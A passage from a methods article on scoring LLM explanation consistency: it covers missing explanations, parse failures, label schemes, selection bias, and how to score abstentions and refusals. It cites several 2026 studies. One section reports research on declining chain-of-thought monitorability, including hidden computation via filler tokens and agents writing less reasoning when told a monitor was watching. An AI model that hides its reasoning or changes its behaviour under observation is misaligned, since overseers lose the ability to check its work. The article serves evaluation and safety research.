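Han and colleagues report the score for completeness and state that they excluded all 1,075 paper-review items for Qwen3-8B from their later analyses. However, their main averages match the scores for individual tasks only if these items are included. Removing them changes some averages much more than others:

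| Average pass rate | As published | Without Qwen3-8B's paper reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all tasks | 42.0% | about 49% |
| Paper review, all models | 58.0% | about 69% |
| All models and tasks | 50.3% | about 51% |

Excluding the Qwen3-8B items hardly changes the overall result, but it does change how the tasks compare. The published score for paper review is 58%, about level with the logic and table-reading tasks. Without those items, it is close to the score for the legal task, which has the highest average at 70%.

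Missing reasoning may also have lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on other tasks. Its normal outputs on the logic task averaged 98 tokens, while every other model averaged more than 400. Inconsistency in normal outputs accounts for 47% of its failures, compared with at most 15% for any other model. Han and colleagues link this to sparse or missing justifications.

The number of scored pairs is a poor guide to how much reasoning was missing. Qwen3-8B had 5,543 scored pairs after the paper reviews were removed. MiMo-RL-Zero, a model from Xiaomi, had only 3,897, but 2,810 of its 3,289 exclusions were made because the inserted argument agreed with the model's own reasoning. Such agreement accounted for 86% of exclusions across all twelve models. A reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that MiMo-RL-Zero was the model that left out its reasoning.

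The two benchmarks would have treated each other's unexplained answers very differently. RFEval ran its models at temperature 0, so Qwen3-8B would probably have repeated most of its verdicts on the papers and done well on the SecLLMHolmes repeat test, even without giving any reasoning. RFEval's rules would have excluded chat-bison's ten identical verdicts without reasons, or failed them if the program handled them as it did Qwen3-8B's.

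## Recording what each output contains before scoring it

Qwen3-8B scored 3% on paper reviews apparently because a program graded outputs that the benchmark's own rules excluded. Evaluators can avoid this kind of error by finding out what each output contains before they score anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the complete raw output and the reason the call ended.
2. Record whether there is an answer and, in a separate field, whether there is an explanation.
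3. Give the output one label from a fixed list.
4. Check a sample of the labels by hand.
5. Score consistency on the outputs that have both an answer and an explanation, and keep a count of the rest.

### Saving the raw output

The raw output is everything the provider sent back, not just the letter or number that a program extracted from it. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate everyday behavior, such as singing or arguing, in different situations. The scale ran from −2.5 to 2.5, and the prompt told the model to write only a number. They made five calls for each combination of society and scenario, 67,340 in total. Because of a parsing fault, the program filled in the rating column for only 15.6% of those calls. The researchers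 had saved every reply, so they could extract all the ratings again without calling the model.

The fault had affected their results. Before the correction, differences between societies in GPT-5's estimates were on average 58% as large as in the survey of real people, and the average correlation between the estimates and the survey was 0.21. Afterward, the figures were 49% and 0.27. Averages based on fewer replies are noisier, and noise would raise the first figure and lower the second, so it may explain both changes.

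It matters why each call ended, because blank outputs look alike. Eriksson and colleagues made 82,935 calls to GPT-5, including those for a smaller set of questions about norms twenty years earlier, and 84 returned no content. Of these, 74 were failed requests, nine had reached the output limit, and one returned an empty string without reaching the limit.

It also helps to save the prompt, the settings, the model version, the provider and the number of reasoning tokens. Evaluators who retry failed calls should save every attempt, since keeping only the successful one removes the failures from the count.

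### Recording the answer and the explanation separately

A single "valid" or "invalid" field does not show which part of an output is missing. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, recorded the parts separately when they tested ten models that handle images and text. In one task, a model is given a film's poster or a summary of its plot and names the genres. It then reports which genres it would name if it had both, and whether the input it received was enough. These self-reports are a structured kind of explanation because they describe what the answer depends on.

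The models had to put each part on its own line after a fixed label, such as "SUFFICIENCY:". Of 45,514 outputs that should have included a self-report, 41,396 finished. The finished outputs break down as follows:

| What the program could read | Outputs | Share of finished outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and self-report | 40,141 | 97.0% |
| Answer only | 610 | 1.5% |
| Self-report only | 173 | 0.4% |
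| Neither | 472 | 1.1% |

When the researchers asked for only an answer, the program failed to extract it from just 20 of 45,881 finished outputs. When they also asked for a self-report, it failed to extract the answer from 645 of 41,396. Asking for an explanation can therefore make the answer harder to extract.

Most of the losses came from a few combinations of model and task. On a problem about the maximum flow through a network, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B finished 122 outputs when it received the network as a table of numbers. In 87 of them (71%), the parser found no statement about whether the input was sufficient, although nearly all the model's outputs on this problem had a readable answer. When Javadov and colleagues inspected the affected outputs, they found the word SUFFICIENT or INSUFFICIENT on a line of its own, without the label the parser required. Without that inspection, an evaluator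 could easily have concluded that the model usually leaves out its explanation. If all 87 outputs contain the unlabeled word, the missingness bounds for this group are 71 points wide only because of the parser, and a small change to it would bring the bounds together.

### Choosing one label

The table below adds three labels (explanation without answer, truncated output and failed call) to the output types defined earlier, and gives the usual cause of each. The last column matters for interpreting the counts. For example, a high rate of failed calls is no reason to mark down a model.

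| Label | What distinguishes it | Usually caused by |
|---|---|---|
| Explained answer | An answer and at least one reason that is not just the answer again | Model |
| Missing explanation | An answer without reasons, in a call that ended normally | Model; provider, if it withholds the reasoning; evaluator, if the prompt or settings discourage reasons |
| Explanation without answer | Reasons but no final answer, in a call that ended normally | Model |
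| Abstention | Text stating that the model doesn't know or that the question has no answer | Model |
| Refusal | Text declining on grounds of policy or role, or a notice that the provider blocked the request | Model or provider |
| Empty output | No usable text, although the call completed below the token limit | Model or provider |
| Truncated output | A stop reason showing that the output reached the token limit | Evaluator, if the limit is too low; model, if it rambles or repeats itself |
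| Failed call | An error or timeout in place of a completed response | Provider or evaluator's software |
| Parse failure | An answer or explanation that a person can find but the program did not | Evaluator's program, often after the model departs from the format |

Several labels can fit the same output. For example, a truncated output may also be unreadable to the program, so the evaluator needs to check the labels in a fixed order. A reasonable order is failed call, truncated output, empty output, refusal and abstention. If none of these applies, the two fields for answer and explanation decide the label. Those fields are worth filling in for truncated outputs too, because a model may have given its answer before it reached the length limit.

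The order of the checks affects the counts. Javadov and colleagues check for repetition loops and truncation before they check whether an output is readable. On the film task with reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5 9B reached the token limit in 48.8% of outputs and got stuck in a loop in another 28.9%. Its parse-failure rate was 0.0%, but that is weak evidence of how well it follows the format, since only 22.3% of the outputs finished. The researchers therefore also report parse failures as a share of finished outputs.

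Parse failure has to come last because a parser can't detect its own failures. It can record only that it found nothing in a text that isn't blank. A person, or a second program with looser rules, then has to decide whether the text contains an answer, an abstention or a refusal. Few parse failures should remain once the evaluator has fixed the parser and rerun it on the saved outputs.

A program can also extract an answer from a reply that doesn't contain one. GPT-5 declined in words in 195 of Eriksson and colleagues' calls. Some of these replies included a number on the rating scale, but it was a general estimate rather than one for the society in question, so the researchers excluded it. They counted every reply that declined in words as a refusal, so some of the 195 may be abstentions under the table's definitions, which matters when the evaluator decides how to score them.

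Some labels depend on signals that not every provider supplies. Javadov and colleagues could detect repetition loops only in the models they ran on their own hardware. They could detect refusals only in the two proprietary models, where the provider blocked the request and returned no text. All 34 refusals involved a film poster. For the other models, they entered "n/a" instead of zero.

### What counts as an explanation

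On the train item, the output "B" has no explanation. The output "It takes 2 hours 30 minutes, so B" is worded like an explanation but only repeats the text of option B. A judge model that checks whether the reasons support the answer will almost certainly pass it, because the reason and the answer are the same statement. Restatements should therefore count as missing explanations.

To apply this rule, the evaluator can delete the answer from the output, including the wording of the chosen option, and check whether anything left favors one option over another. For example, "14:50 to 16:50 is two hours, and 16:50 to 17:20 is thirty minutes" passes this test. The remaining text doesn't have to favor the option the model chose, because reasons for a different option make the explanation inconsistent rather than missing.

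A minimum word count is easier to program than the deletion rule but works badly. It would reject "14:50 + 2:30 = 17:20", which is a complete explanation, and accept an answer that reaches fifty words by repeating the question. The deletion rule is also weak for questions like "What is the capital of France?", where there may be nothing useful to add to "Paris." It makes sense to leave such questions out of a test of explanations from the start.

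The choice of rule affects some scores much more than others. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives real reasons for 120 of its answers, and 108 of those explanations support the answer. For another 30 it only restates the answer, and for the remaining 50 it gives only a letter.

| Score | Restatements count as explanations | Restatements count as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rate | 150 / 200 = 75% | 120 / 200 = 60% |
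| Conditional consistency | 138 / 150 = 92% | 108 / 120 = 90% |
| Explained-and-consistent rate | 138 / 200 = 69% | 108 / 200 = 54% |

An evaluator who looked only at conditional consistency would hardly notice the difference.

In some designs, a repeated answer is a valid response. Javadov and colleagues asked models what they would answer with the extra input, and told them to repeat their answer if it would not change. When the researchers removed that instruction for two models, the median share of film-task outputs that predicted a change rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Some of the repeated answers may therefore have been defaults rather than real predictions, and the text alone doesn't show which ones.

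### Hidden and unwritten reasoning

If an output contains only an answer, the model may have written reasoning that the provider withheld, or it may have written none. The reasoning token count can distinguish the two cases. Eriksson and colleagues tested four models, and nearly every reply was a bare number. GPT-5 used a median of 320 reasoning tokens per call, and GPT-5.4 used none. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a median of 294, although the researchers had planned to run it without reasoning and had set its reasoning budget to the lowest value the provider allowed. They did not record the count for Claude Opus 4.6.

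Neither case gives the evaluator reasons to compare with the answer, so both count as missing explanations in a test that needs them. Because the causes differ, an extra field should record whether the reasoning was visible, summarized, withheld, absent or unknown. If the provider supplies no token count, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "absent."

Models are likely to leave their reasoning unwritten more often as they get better at solving hard problems without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.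 In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes.

Other tests show a similar jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the same method and estimates 15 to 40 minutes for the newer model. That estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tests, so the researchers had to add ten hypothetical harder tests and assume it would score zero on them.

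The individual scores are more reliable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Astra got 89% right with no reasoning tokens, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. On competition math it got 77%, and adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt as filler raised that by about 12 points. The filler contained no information about the problems, so the model was evidently using the extra tokens for computation that did not appear in its output.

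OpenAI's own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, and predicts that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as they improve. A correct answer to a hard question is therefore no longer good evidence that the model wrote out its reasoning somewhere. But these experiments prevented models from writing out their reasoning, so they show what models can do, not how often they leave out reasons in ordinary use.

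Asking the model again with a firmer request for reasons produces a new output rather than recovering the missing explanation, and the new explanation may belong to a different answer. In Javadov and colleagues' tests, asking for a self-report lowered the open-weight models' task performance by a median of 3.6 points and changed some answers even though the input was the same.

### Checking the labels

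The hand check has to include outputs in which the program found nothing. In Eriksson and colleagues' main GPT-5 data, all 10,503 ratings in the faulty column matched the raw replies. Checking only those rows would have revealed no errors, even though the program had missed more than five-sixths of the ratings.

A random sample can also miss rare labels. In the same study, 279 GPT-5 calls, about 0.3% of the total, ended in a refusal or no content, so a random sample of 200 calls would include fewer than one of them on average. Sampling each label separately is better, for example by drawing 50 outputs per label, or all of them if there are fewer. If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, with 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 outputs and 1% for 300.

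Some quick checks can show where to look first. The simplest is to compare the number of answers the program extracted with the number of replies that aren't blank. In the norms study, this comparison would have exposed the fault immediately.

Sorting outputs by length and reading the shortest ones is also quick, and would have revealed Qwen3-8B's paper reviews, which averaged 27 tokens. Short outputs aren't always faulty, so it makes sense to compare lengths within a task.

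An explanation repeated across many different questions is another warning sign, because it may be an error message, a standard refusal or filler. Identical answers are less suspicious. In the norms study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave one scenario the same rating for every society, and those replies were valid.

The evaluator should also compare explanation rates across tasks and prompts. On the network problem, 97.7% of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's outputs were usable with both a drawing and a table of numbers, but only 27.3% were usable with the table alone and 35.2% with the drawing alone. Such a large gap between versions of the same problem suggests a formatting issue, which was the cause here. The prompt can also change how much a model actually writes. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

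The evaluator also needs to record what each of the judge's outputs contains, because a judge model can return text that the program cannot read. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning, unreadable judge outputs removed 7 of 131 items from one coding benchmark and 8 of 127 from another. If the evaluator doesn't record these cases separately, they look like items the tested model failed to explain.

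## Checking whether the explained items are a fair sample

An evaluator who labels every output correctly knows how many explanations are missing, but the consistency score can still be misleading because conditional consistency covers only the explained items. A model may explain the items that are easy for it and skip the rest.

### How selection changes the score

Suppose a test has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. When a model explains its answer, the explanation supports the answer 90% of the time on easy items and 60% of the time on hard ones. The model explains 90 of the easy items but 10 of the hard ones.

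| Items | Attempted | Explained | Explanation supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 87 |

The model's conditional consistency is 87 / 100, or 87%. If it explained every item and its explanations supported the answer at the same rates, 90 easy and 60 hard explanations would support the answer, and the score would be 150 / 200, or 75%. If it had instead explained 10 easy items and 90 hard ones, the score would be 63%. The explanation rate is 50% in both selective cases, so the evaluator can't tell from the rate alone whether the score is too high or too low.

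The size of the error follows a general formula:

conditional consistency − full score = covariance / explanation rate

The covariance measures how much the chance of explaining an item and the chance of being consistent on it rise and fall together. In the example it is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) / 2 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.06, and dividing that by 0.5 gives the 12-point gap. If the two chances are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the score is right on average, however many explanations are missing. A longer test of the same kind doesn't shrink the gap, just as it doesn't narrow the missingness bounds.

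Selection can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model explains all 200 items and is consistent on 93% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. It is better than the first model on both kinds of item, but its score is 79%, 8 points lower. The missingness bounds for the first model run from 43.5% to 93.5%, which shows that its score is uncertain, but the range is too wide to settle which model is better.

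### The economics exam experiment

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured how often models explain themselves with and without being asked. The test has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem has a plain version and a version with a red herring, an irrelevant passage of about 37 words that looks useful but doesn't change the answer. The models were given each version both with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." at the end.

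Thirty-eight models answered all four combinations five times each, in separate calls. Of the 45,600 planned responses, 45,402 received a score. The other 198 were truncated or failed calls, spread evenly over the four combinations. xAI's Grok 4.3, which was not among the 38 models, did most of the grading.

| | Plain, no request | Red herring, no request | Plain, request | Red herring, request |
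|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 11,344 | 11,358 | 11,353 | 11,347 |
| Correct answer | 55.2% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Contains an explanation | 61.2% | 55.3% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Correct reasoning | left blank | left blank | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | left blank | left blank | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Answer stability | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.878 | 0.869 |

Answer stability, a form of answer agreement, equals (5 − a) / 5, where a is the number of times the answer changed over the five runs. It stayed between 0.860 and 0.878 while the explanation rate ranged from 55% to 93%, so an evaluator who tracked only stability would not have noticed that about four in ten unprompted responses included no reasons. The averages also don't show that, with the red herring, models that reason by default became slightly less stable, while models with no reasoning mode became slightly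 more stable because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Akimitsu left four cells blank on purpose. When models weren't asked to explain their answers, only the 13,095 responses with a volunteered explanation had reasoning to grade, and these are a self-selected group. The red herring also changed that group's makeup by lowering the explanation rate from 61.2% to 55.3%. A change in the quality of the explanations could therefore mean that the red herring affected the models' reasoning, or only that it affected which responses had an explanation.

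Across both unprompted conditions, 56.5% of the volunteered explanations had correct reasoning. A rough estimate of the effect of selection assumes that this rate held for the plain problems, so that 346 of the 612 explanations in every 1,000 responses were correct, and that the red herring's only effect was to remove 59 of the 612. The share with correct reasoning would then rise to 63% (346 / 553) if all 59 were incorrect, or fall to 52% (287 / 553) if all 59 were correct. When explanations were requested and nearly every response had one, the red herring lowered correct reasoning by 12 points, so selection alone could hide about half of an effect that size.

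Based on the published counts, the explained responses appear to have been correct more often than the others. The judge found correct reasoning in 7,395 volunteered explanations. If nearly all of those also had the right final answer, at least 56% of the explained responses were right, compared with at most about 40% of the unexplained ones. Easier problems may account for only part of that gap. Better models may explain their answers more often, and writing out the steps probably improves accuracy, since requesting an explanation raised it by about 6 points.

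Answer-explanation consistency differs much less between volunteered and requested explanations. The answer followed from the reasoning in 92.6% of volunteered explanations. The figure for requested explanations is about 85%, but it covers every response in those conditions, including the 7% with no explanation. If the judge marked those as failures, which seems likely, the rate among explained responses was about 92%, and almost all of the 7-point gap comes from the different denominators.

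A response that leaves out a requested explanation scores zero for correct reasoning. In pilot runs, GPT-5.5 often gave only a single word or number when asked to explain its answer, even though it had used several hundred hidden reasoning tokens. Akimitsu argues that such a model has not met the request, "whatever it did in private." When the prompt doesn't ask for reasons, the same reply is complete, so its reasoning score is left blank.

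Counting missing explanations as failures mixes failure to explain with bad reasoning. On the plain problems, 57.9% of all responses had correct reasoning, compared with about 62% of responses that included an explanation. But this rule keeps every response in the denominator, and the plain and red-herring scores cover the same problems.

Requesting an explanation also narrows the range in which answer-explanation consistency could fall, given the missing explanations. That range was 54% to 96% without a request and about 85% to 92% with one, again assuming that missing explanations counted as failures.

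### When the test condition changes what is missing

The same problem arises when whole answers are missing. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges, giving each model the same item under two differently worded instructions and counting how often the verdicts matched. In one of the four tasks, the models judged which of two medical passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of the calls on this task and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same prompts, declined none.

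When a judge refuses an item, there is no pair of verdicts to compare, so the three judges' scores cover different items. To check whether this mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues recomputed the scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three judges answered under both wordings. No score changed by more than 0.008, so the difference in items does not explain the gap between the judges.

That check doesn't show how Sonnet would have judged the items it declined. Its agreement score could lie anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how the 130 pairs with no usable comparison would have turned out. The refusals were also unlikely to be random, because a cautious model is most likely to decline sensitive topics. A change of wording can also lead a judge to refuse. That refusal is one of the effects the test is supposed to measure, and dropping the pair removes it from the score.

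Pate, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* that non-response varied with the experimental condition. They gave ten models the materials from four political psychology experiments in which people read about a policy and rated their support for it. In the experiment on an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku left out answers only when told it would have to justify its party affiliation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 left out many answers when the prompt contained no such instruction.

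In another experiment, on oil drilling and an immigration bill, six models skipped the question most often in the control condition, which gave no arguments or party positions. The experiment measures every other condition as a change from the control, so if a model gave only a few control answers, those few could produce an apparent shift in opinion.

Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its responses were missing in any condition. Only three of the ten models had enough responses for all four experiments. The rule prevents averages based on a handful of answers, but it selects the sample by model instead of by response. The remaining results describe models that readily give political opinions, and these models may differ from the others in other ways too.

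### Comparing by difficulty and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to report consistency separately for easy and hard items. In the worked example, this gives 90% for easy items and 60% for hard ones, and the model that explains everything correctly scores higher in both groups. However, the hard group has only ten explanations, six of them consistent, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

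The evaluator also needs a measure of difficulty, and a model's own rating is a poor one. Akimitsu had the models rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. From the quarter of plain problems rated easiest to the quarter rated hardest, accuracy was 67%, 68%, 59% and 38%. The models could pick out the hardest problems but barely distinguished among the rest. A better measure is how often other models get the item right, which ranged from 0.3% to 98.7% for the plain exam problems. If there is no answer key, low agreement among other models' answers may be a rough sign of difficulty.

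Once the items are in groups, the evaluator can reweight the score to match the full test:

reweighted consistency = sum over groups of (group's share of all items × consistency among its explained items)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%, which is the score the model would get if it explained everything. The correction makes the score less precise. Each hard explanation now represents ten items, so changing the judgment on one moves the total by 5 points. The standard error rises from about 3 points to about 8.

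Reweighting also assumes that the explained items in each group are like the unexplained ones. Suppose the model explained the ten easiest of the hard items, and would have been consistent on only 40% of the other 90. The full score would then be 66%, but the reweighted score would still be 75%. Finer groups reduce this risk but leave fewer explanations in each group.

Whether a model explains its answer may depend on something other than difficulty. In SecLLMHolmes, for example, whether the PaLM2 models gave an explanation seemed to depend on their verdict, so an evaluator would need to group their outputs by verdict rather than by difficulty. If a group has no explanations, weighting can't correct for the missing ones, and the evaluator can use only the missingness bounds for that group.

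### Comparing models on the same items

Another option is to compare two models only on the items that both explained. In the worked example, these are the 90 easy and 10 hard items that the first model explained. The second model would be consistent on about 90% of them, compared with 87% for the first, so the better model now scores higher.

Neither figure estimates performance on the whole test, because the shared items are mostly easy. The comparison can still favor the selective model if it explained the items it found easy, because the other model may have found some of them hard. The shared set also shrinks as the evaluator adds models. Three judges in *JudgeSense* had 187 items in common, and 25 judges could have far fewer.

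Filters that evaluators apply for good reasons can create the same mismatch. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations by changing the input. In one test, a model edits a positive movie review to make it negative, and a fresh session then classifies the edited review. They scored only the items that the model had first classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that had misread a positive review as negative could pass by returning the review unchanged.

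The filter makes each score easier to interpret, but the models differed widely in accuracy, so their scores cover different items. To rank the models, an evaluator would need to compare them only on items that all of them classified correctly.

### Asking again for a reason

The evaluator can also request the missing explanations, but rerunning an item with a new prompt can change the answer, as it did in Javadov and colleagues' tests. In the economics experiment, the request that produced more explanations also raised accuracy.

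Pate and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told five models to give their reasoning before the final answer. Mixtral 8x7B, which had given enough answers for the main analysis in only one of the four experiments, now gave enough in all four. The new prompt also dropped the instruction to reply in a fixed numeric format, which may account for some of the extra answers. The models' behavior also changed. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, the correlation between GPT-4o mini's support for a policy and its ratings of the arguments rose from 0.53 to 0.79.

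A follow-up question that keeps the original answer fixed avoids such changes. But the answer is then already in the model's context, so the explanation may be a justification made after the fact. Magistrali and Shani (2026) faced this problem in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, which simulated security monitoring. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss an alert, and each agent gave a one-sentence reason.

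The software chose between the two actions at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the chosen action could contradict the reason the model had already written. When that happened, the software discarded the reason. If other agents were going to see a reason, the software then asked the model for a new one that fit the action. Magistrali and Shani call these replacements "post hoc justifications."

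| Share of decisions | Reasons visible to other agents | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original reason contradicted the action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Replaced with a new reason | 11.0% | 0% |
| Left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

These figures cover 92,874 decisions with visible reasons and 51,482 with hidden reasons. About one decision in six in the visible condition had no reason, even with a procedure for replacing discarded reasons.

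Scoring the stored reasons would give a misleadingly high consistency score. In the visible condition, 72.8% of decisions kept their original reason and 11.0% had a new one, for an explanation rate of 83.8%. If the new reasons all fit their actions, as intended, conditional consistency would be 100%, even though 27.2% of the original reasons contradicted the action. Those contradictions come partly from drawing the action separately, so their rate is not an estimate of how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use. They are most likely when the model is almost evenly split between the two actions, so the empty reasons are probably concentrated in close decisions, which would make the explained decisions an unrepresentative sample.

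The evaluator should record later explanations in a separate field and score them separately. To check for selection, the evaluator can ask the same follow-up question about random samples of explained and unexplained items. Both sets of explanations then come after the answer, so comparing them is fairer than comparing late explanations with original ones. If the follow-up explanations support the answer for 88% of the items the model had already explained but only 65% of those it had skipped, the original score is probably too high. Similar rates would be some reassurance, although a model that is good at defending any answer could also produce them.

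## Scoring abstentions, refusals and empty outputs

Asking again can recover a missing reason, but some outputs contain no answer to explain. How to score them depends on the question. If the train item left out the arrival time, "I can't tell" would be the right answer. If both times are given, the same reply leaves the user without an answer but gives them no false information. An empty output contains no judgment about the question.

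### Recommended treatment

| Output | Correctness | Answer agreement | Answer-explanation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, unanswerable item | Right | An answer like any other | Score its reason separately |
| Abstention, answerable item | Neither right nor wrong | Report its share of samples next to the agreement among real answers | Score its reason separately |
| Refusal | No credit, with its own count | As for an abstention on an answerable item, with its own share | In the total, but not among the explained items |
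| Empty output | No credit, with its own count | Never a match, even with another empty output | In the total, but not among the explained items |

Some evaluators count an abstention on an answerable question as wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how often users get the right answer, and it stops a model from raising its accuracy by answering only the easy questions.

The benchmark in *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that can recall individual historical dates can also combine them, for example to put events in order. The prompt tells the model to reply "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if it is uncertain. That reply earns credit only if the fact is unknowable, such as one about an invented person. For real events it counts as wrong, and so does any output from which the scoring program can't extract an answer.

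Counting abstentions as failures makes the failures harder to interpret, because declining to compare two dates is a different problem from comparing them wrongly. One model abstained when asked whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of World War I came first, although it could give both dates correctly. In two smaller tests, Yu and colleagues attributed 181 failures to the models rather than to scoring or formatting, and 27 of those were abstentions.

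The rule for unknowable facts was also hard to apply. In a check of 50 questions about invented people and places, the judge model marked 46 correct abstentions as wrong because the answer key listed a made-up name. Yu and colleagues had already excluded such questions from their main results. Evaluators can avoid this problem by listing abstention as the correct answer to every unanswerable question.

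Refusals are better counted separately from abstentions, even though the user gets no answer either way. A refusal gives no information about what the model knows, and a change to the wording or to a safety filter may remove it. In a test of harmful requests, where refusing can be right, the answer key should list refusal as an accepted response.

Dropping empty outputs is fair if the evaluator's own settings caused them, such as a token limit that was too low. Even then, fixing the setting and rerunning the affected items is better than treating the rest as the whole test.

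### Abstentions and answer agreement

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same question five times and gets A, A, abstain, abstain, abstain. There are three ways to compute the answer agreement:

| Rule | Calculation | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the abstentions | 2 / 2 | 100% for A |
| Count abstaining as an answer | 3 / 5 | 60% for abstaining |
| Count A over all samples | 2 / 5 | 40% for A |

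The 100% is based on a single pair of outputs. If the model had answered only once, the most common answer would still have a share of 1 / 1, or 100%, while the pair formula would give 0 / 0.

For an answerable item, it is clearest to report both a 40% answer rate and 100% agreement among those answers. Multiplying these gives the 40% in the last row. For an unanswerable item, the 60% abstention rate matters more, because it measures how reliably the model gives the right response.

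A model that always abstains agrees with itself perfectly if abstaining counts as an answer. If the evaluator drops abstentions, the model's agreement is undefined. The model would also get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, so a test of abstention needs answerable questions too.

Refusals can raise agreement in the same way. Cho, Cho and Seo (2025), in *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, asked chatbots from March 2024 about 13 North Korean topics, five times each. Seven topics were false rumors, such as the claim that North Korea had announced a successful mission to the sun. They labeled each response true, false, uncertain or refusal, and defined consistency as 1 divided by the number of different labels a topic received. By this measure, the five samples above would score 1 / 2. Their "refusal" label includes responses that take no position,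 so it covers some abstentions.

| Responses to the false rumors | Refusals | Correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, in English | 57% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, in English | 14% | 69% | 0.64 |
| Gemini, in Korean | 57% | 17% | 0.50 |

Gemini's perfect consistency score in English means that it gave each rumor the same label all five times. It must therefore have refused to judge four of the seven rumors every time, judged two correctly every time and got one wrong every time. Without the refusals, its score would still be 1.00, but it would be based on only three rumors. Claude 3 Sonnet was right more than twice as often but had a much lower consistency score.

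In Korean, Gemini refused just as often but scored only 0.50, because it refused some rumors in one run and responded to them in another. Refusals raise agreement when a model refuses the same items every time, and lower it when the model refuses an item in only some runs. Both patterns can produce the same overall refusal rate, so an evaluator also needs the rate for each item. Cho and colleagues argue that even one refusal in five should count against consistency, since it can change how a user sees the model.

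Shared abstentions can also make two prompts look more alike than they are. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 122 questions under three prompts. The model had learned all the individual facts it needed. The last column below excludes the questions on which it abstained.

| Prompt | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Right, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning, then the answer | 3.3% | 26.2% | 27% |
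| Answer only | 25.4% | 19.7% | 26% |
| Plain text, no required format | 45.9% | 15.6% | 29% |

The model gave the same response to 58.2% of the questions (71) under the two prompts that did not ask for reasoning, and to 32.0% (39) under the reasoning prompt and the answer-only prompt. Up to 31 of the 71 matches could be shared abstentions. Removing all 31 would leave 40, so shared abstention could account for nearly the whole difference, which fits the researchers' explanation.

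The table also shows what happens to accuracy when abstentions count as wrong. It fell by more than 10 points from the first prompt to the last, yet the model was right about equally often on the questions it attempted. (It attempted different questions under each prompt, and a cruder program extracted the plain-text answers, so the comparison is rough.)

### The reason for abstaining

A model can abstain correctly but give a wrong reason, or no reason. Several recent studies therefore score the abstention and its reason separately.

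In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested models on unanswerable questions, which had missing information, false premises or unknown answers. They recorded how often a model abstained, and how often it also correctly identified what was missing or wrong. They trained a small model, Abstain-R1, to do both.

| Model | Abstained | Abstained with a correct reason | Correct reason, as a share of abstentions |
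|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 89.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 80.9% |

Qwen2.5 7B looks fairly capable if only the abstentions count, but it almost never gave a correct reason. It could do so more often with help. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, the share of questions with a correct reason rose to 36.7%, while the abstention rate stayed about the same.

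The ranking of the other two models reverses depending on the denominator, as it does for models with missing explanations. DeepSeek-R1 is 8 points ahead when the denominator includes only its abstentions and 9 points behind when it includes all the unanswerable questions.

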